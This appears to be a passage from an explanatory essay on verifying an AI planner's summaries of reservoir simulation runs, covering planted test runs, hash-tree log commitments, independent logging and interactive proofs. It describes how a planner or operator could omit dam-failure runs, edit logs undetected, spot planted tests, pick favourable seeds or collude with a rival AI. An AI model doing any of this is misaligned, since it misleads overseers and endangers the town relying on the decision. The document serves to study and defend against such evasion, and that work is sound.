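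Staff can test the writer, rather than a particular summary, by planting a few runs in a copy of the log. The planted runs have an outcome so serious that any faithful summary would have to mention it, such as the dam failing at night while the only evacuation road is under water. Staff ask the writer to summarize the copy, check whether the summary mentions that outcome, and then discard it, since the overseer's summary comes from the original log. If the writer mentions the planted outcome in all of 30 trials, its rate of leaving out such outcomes is probably below 10%, by the same rule of 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 300 trials without an omission.

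Researchers have used planted material to test checkers and reviewers. For each number, Alfaqeeh and colleagues' decoys included an extra false value that played no part in certification. The checker would have certified only 1.3% of these extra values, while a search for the number anywhere accepted 88%. They measured this without labelling any claims by hand. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in files to see whether agents that claimed a full review had found them.

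Planted runs are easy to summarise but hard to make convincing. When Gunsilius and colleagues first gave agents subsamples, the agents noticed that the data didn't match the accompanying description, and some spent part of their analysis trying to reconcile them. A writer that recognises a planted run may mention it only because it looks planted. Staff should therefore produce the runs with the planner's own simulator, by forcing a rare storm or a jammed gate, and update every total in the copied log to match.

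## Can the check work if the system controls the run log?

Checking a summary against the run log works only if the log is complete and accurate. A planner that writes its own log could omit or change runs, and so could the company that operates it. If the operator replaced the 40 seasons in which Plan A's dam fails with 40 ordinary seasons, the log would still have 10,000 runs, but Plan A's mean loss would fall from 11.62 to about 3.6, well below Plan B's 8.19. Every count in the summary would match the log, and every run that staff sampled would be genuine.

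AI agents' records already have this weakness. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen frameworks for running agents. In all of them, only the harness, the program that passes messages between a language model and its tools, wrote the record. Records can also lose content without dishonesty. One widely used harness, SWE-agent, refused some of the model's replies, mostly because they contained several tool calls at once, and saved neither the reply nor the refusal, which left gaps in 19 of 28 runs in one set. A simulator could similarly drop runs that crash, and it might crash most often in extreme storms.

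### Committing to a log

A cryptographic commitment prevents the planner from changing its log later without being caught. It uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. For Plan A, the steps would be:

1. When a run finishes, the planner computes a fingerprint of its full record, including the weather, the gate positions and the outcome.
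2. After the last run, the planner joins the fingerprints in pairs and computes a new fingerprint for each pair. It repeats this until only one is left. Cryptographers call the result a hash tree, or Merkle tree, and the last fingerprint its root.
3. The planner sends the root and the number of runs to the overseer before anyone writes the summary.
4. The overseer's staff pick run numbers at random.
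5. For each of these runs, the planner hands over the record and the other fingerprints needed to recompute the root. If the result doesn't match the root the overseer already has, the record has changed.

The planner has to send the root before it sends the summary and before it can tell which runs the staff will pick. Otherwise, it could change the log to match the summary, or alter only the runs that will be picked.

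With 10,000 runs, each proof needs 14 fingerprints, because it takes 14 rounds of pairing to reduce 10,000 fingerprints to one. At a common size of 32 bytes each, that is 448 bytes. Doubling the number of runs adds only one fingerprint to each proof. *Right to History* (2026) reports that the design in Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* needs about 3 KB of proof for a log of 80 million events. Similar trees already protect billions of the certificates that identify websites.

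Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built such a log for AI agents. In tests on artificial workloads, it detected every edit, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms. It added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, so logging 10,000 runs with one entry each would add about half a second and 5 MB. Agent Flight Recorder also publishes its roots on a public blockchain, to help settle disputes between organisations that don't both trust any third party. An overseer who receives the root directly doesn't need the blockchain.

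Even with a root, the planner could withhold the records behind it by claiming that a file was corrupted. The overseer should therefore count every run the planner fails to produce as a dam failure.

### Runs that never reach the log

A commitment can't show whether the log was complete or true when the commitment was made. If the operator replaces the 40 failures before computing the root, every proof will still succeed. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their system's goals. Dai and colleagues showed the problem by making a harness write false records. It left out a model reply in 14 runs and added an invented sentence in another 14. The harness protected its record with a hash chain, in which each entry includes the fingerprint of the one before, and the chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

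*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that a stronger seal wouldn't help. Two planners could submit identical logs of 10,000 seasons, where one ran exactly those seasons and the other ran 10,040 and left out 40 in which the dam failed. Someone who sees only the logs has to reach the same verdict on both, and so can't safely confirm that either log is complete. The same argument applies to any signature or fingerprint calculated from what the planner submits.

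Careful reading doesn't reliably catch altered records either. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, one of the better language models flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of clean ones. Human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of altered records and 10% of clean ones. The researchers got much better results by logging the traffic between the harness and the model from outside the harness, then automatically comparing that log with the harness's own record. On one set of runs, with the rules fixed beforehand, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

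The simulator is the natural place to keep a second log of a planner's runs. If it runs on a server that the planner's operator doesn't control, the server can record every run and staff can compare the two logs. But the planner must not be able to run the simulator anywhere else. With a private copy, it could find out which seasons are calm and then request only those from the official simulator.

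The overseer can prevent this by taking the choice of seasons away from the planner. Simulated weather usually comes from a random number generator, which produces the same season each time it is given the same starting number, called a seed. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) suggests choosing such numbers through a trusted third party or from a public value that nobody can predict, such as a lottery result. The planner would first commit to Plans A and B, and the lottery would then determine seasons 1 to 10,000. A missing season would leave a gap in the numbering, and anyone with the simulator could rerun season 7,312 to check its outcome. Because the planner commits to the plans first, it also can't tune them to those seasons.

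Special hardware can help show which program produced the results. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes running AI safety tests inside a protected part of a processor and publishing the results in a public registry. The processor certifies which code ran. An operator could still run the certified program ten times and publish only the best result, unless the registry also records each time the program starts.

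### A report format fixed in advance

Even with a complete log, the writer can still choose which results to report. The overseer can limit this choice by fixing the report's format before the first run. Zhao and colleagues set a similar standard for claims about agents. Before reaching a verdict, the parties must agree on the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle the claim, who writes those records, and the decision rule. For the reservoir, the parties might agree that the page will give the number of dam failures under each plan, whatever the numbers are.

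Medical researchers have tried something similar. In 2015 Kaplan and Irvin compared large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Researchers then began to register their main outcomes in advance, and 2 of 25 later trials found such a benefit. Other practices changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

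Registration also needs enforcement. Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered plans and found misreporting in 58. In many, the researchers left out registered outcomes or added new ones without saying so. A planner's page is easier to check, because a short program can confirm that every required figure is there and matches the log.

Setting a standard in advance can stop researchers from choosing one that their results already meet. Dai and colleagues decided beforehand to rely on a language model's audit of several framework features only if people agreed with at least 80% of its verdicts. Two annotators agreed with 26 of 33, or 79%, so the researchers drew no conclusions about those features.

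A fixed format may have no field for an unexpected result, such as a plan that protects the town but leaves it without drinking water. The writer should therefore not be able to replace any of the required figures, but should be able to add other findings after them.

### Questioning a prover that knows everything

Sometimes the log is too large or too confidential for the overseer to examine in full. Theoretical computer scientists have studied a similar problem, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may lie. Chiesa and Gur (2018) applied this idea to probability distributions in *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing*.

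The prover knows the probability of each of *N* possible outcomes, while the verifier can only draw samples. The prover makes a claim about the distribution, and the two exchange messages until the verifier accepts or rejects it. The verifier must accept a true claim from an honest prover with probability at least 2/3, and must reject a claim that is far from true with probability at least 2/3, whatever the prover does. Repeating the protocol can make both kinds of error rarer.

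A small protocol from Chiesa and Gur tests the claim that no two neighbouring outcomes both occur. Suppose the outcomes are numbered and the verifier draws a 7. It secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to send 7 or 8, then asks the prover for the original number. If the claim is true, 8 never occurs, so the prover can tell that an 8 must have started as a 7. If 7 and 8 both occur, the prover has to guess whether an 8 was shifted. A few samples are enough to catch a false claim, however many possible outcomes there are, whereas a verifier without a prover would need roughly the square root of *N* samples, where *N* is the number of possible outcomes.

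The verifier's coin tosses need to stay secret. Chiesa and Gur prove that a prover can save the verifier far less work if the verifier reveals each toss as it makes it. An overseer's staff should likewise keep their random choices secret until the planner has committed to its answers.

Other claims are harder to verify, such as the number of distinct outcomes and the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the outcomes are. Herman and Rothblum (2022) studied both in *Verifying The Unseen*. The table compares them with two simpler claims. It omits constants, and it also omits logarithmic factors for checks that use a prover.

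| What the verifier wants to know | Samples without a prover | Samples with a prover |
|---|---|---|
| The entropy or the number of distinct outcomes | *N*/log *N* | √*N* |
| That all outcomes are equally likely | √*N* | √*N* |
| That the outcomes are far from equally likely | *N*/log *N* | A constant number |

With a million possible outcomes, √*N* is only a thousand. Herman and Rothblum show that if the verifier has only ordinary samples, no interactive proof can do much better than √*N* for entropy or the number of distinct outcomes.

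*Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles* (Biswas, Bun and colleagues, 2025) gets around this limit by letting the verifier choose two outcomes and draw samples restricted to that pair, which shows how likely each is relative to the other. The number of queries then grows only with a power of the logarithm of *N*. But a reservoir simulator can't easily generate only seasons that end in one of two chosen ways.

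### What changed in the November 2026 paper

The last row of the table comes from *Verification of Statistical Properties* by Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026). They reversed the task of proving that a distribution is uniform, meaning that all outcomes are equally likely, rather than finding a faster way to do it. The honest prover now has to convince the verifier that the distribution is far from uniform, and no prover may succeed when it is close to uniform. They point out that a buyer of data has little reason to want proof that the data looks like random noise.

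In the basic protocol, the verifier tosses a secret coin and sends the prover either a real sample or a fake one from the uniform distribution. The prover guesses which it is. Its best strategy is to answer "real" for any outcome that is more common in the real distribution, and it is then right with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{d}{2}$$

where *d* is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of outcomes. If they are nearly identical, even an all-knowing prover does little better than chance.

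The reversal helps because the claim in the old task is true for only one distribution, the uniform one. The verifier knows that distribution, so it could play the honest prover's part itself. Any protocol for the old task would therefore work without a prover, and tests without a prover need about √*N* samples. In the reversed task, the verifier can't imitate the prover because countless distributions are far from uniform and it doesn't know which one it is sampling.

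The same protocol can compare the real distribution with any other known one. Plans A and B differ by 0.22 across the four kinds of outcome, so a prover could tell their runs apart about 61% of the time. The verifier would need about 200 rounds to distinguish this reliably from chance. If the only difference between the plans were 40 dam failures against 2, the prover would be right 50.2% of the time, and the verifier would need about 750,000 rounds. The number of samples is constant in *N*, but it grows as the difference between the plans gets smaller.

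Couteau and colleagues address the more useful question of whether a claimed average is right. In their simplest protocol, the verifier picks a large set of cases and the prover reports a yes or no for each. The verifier checks that these answers match the claimed average and recomputes a few of them. For the reservoir, staff could ask for the outcomes of all 10,000 numbered seasons. If the planner reported only 2 of the 40 dam failures, rerunning about 760 randomly chosen seasons would give staff a 95% chance of catching a false answer.

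In *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties*, Du, Tankala and colleagues (2026) consider a verifier whose own samples are sensitive. Under strong privacy protection, secret coins no longer give an advantage in protocols with one question and one answer. They withdrew some earlier claims in their November revision because of an error.

### Why these proofs don't certify a page

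These protocols verify mathematical claims, and most sentences in a summary aren't precise enough for that. "Plan A is generally safe" is neither true nor false until someone defines "generally" and "safe". The protocols could check "The dam fails in fewer than 50 of the 10,000 seasons", but someone has to decide that it belongs in the summary.

Many of the protocols also allow small errors across the whole distribution. Like the SelfReflect measure, they could fail to detect that a summary omits all 40 dam failures, so the overseer has to state a separate claim about the dam, with a much smaller margin of error.

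The verifier also needs samples it can trust. If the planner supplies them from a log it has already edited, the verifier will ask about the wrong distribution. Canonne and colleagues call the usual assumption, that each buyer already has many samples of its own, deeply unrealistic. They hope that protocols needing only a few samples will make it practical for the prover to commit to its data and then reveal a handful. But the commitment could still be missing runs. If staff can run the simulator on publicly chosen seeds, they can get trustworthy samples without the planner's help, but only of the simulator's behaviour.

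### Scenarios nobody simulated

If the simulator can't produce a landslide into the reservoir, no run will include one, even if the log is accurate. The runs will also leave out any scenario that the simulator could produce but the planner never tried. Couteau and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that artificial data is rarely what an evaluator wants to know about.

An overseer can ask for extra runs. Engineers might ask what happens if the gates lose power during an extreme storm, a combination that never occurred in the original 10,000 seasons. If the dam fails in 30 of the 50 runs they request, they learn that a power failure in such a storm is dangerous, but not how likely it is. The main objection is that people can request only the scenarios they think of, and a planner that has searched thousands of possibilities may have found dangers that they haven't considered.

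A second simulator, built by a different team, could reveal errors in the first. If one gives 40 dam failures and the other gives 400 for the same weather, the overseer shouldn't rely on either figure until engineers explain the difference. The main objection is that the simulators may share errors, as climate models do. For example, both teams may have used the same short river records and assumptions about concrete.

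A second simulator can't easily verify the first one's rare events either. Couteau and colleagues show how a verifier can check an average when its own scores differ somewhat from the prover's, but it can only detect differences more than twice as large as the average disagreement. The verifier could therefore tell 40 dam failures from 2 only if the simulators disagreed about the dam in fewer than 19 of the 10,000 seasons.

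The overseer could also reward a rival AI system for finding what the planner left out. The rival may have to search widely, but staff can check each finding quickly by looking up a run or repeating a simulation. The overseer should reward only omissions that could affect the decision, so that the rival has no incentive to report trivial ones.

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) shows how much two competing provers can help a verifier choose the better of two models. In a simple version of the protocol, both provers report results for the same cases. If they disagree, the verifier checks one disputed result itself and then accepts all the answers of the prover that was right. For the reservoir, this could replace thousands of reruns with one. For more precise comparisons, the verifier's work stays small, but the provers may need an exponential amount of computing.

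The main objection is that the guarantee requires at least one prover to be honest. Canetti and colleagues think their protocols often still work when both provers are self-interested but want opposite results. This doesn't help if the planner and its rival collude, or if they are copies of one model with the same blind spots. They would then agree on the wrong answer, leaving no dispute for the staff to check. In a dispute about the real dam, the staff also can't look up the result until the storm comes.
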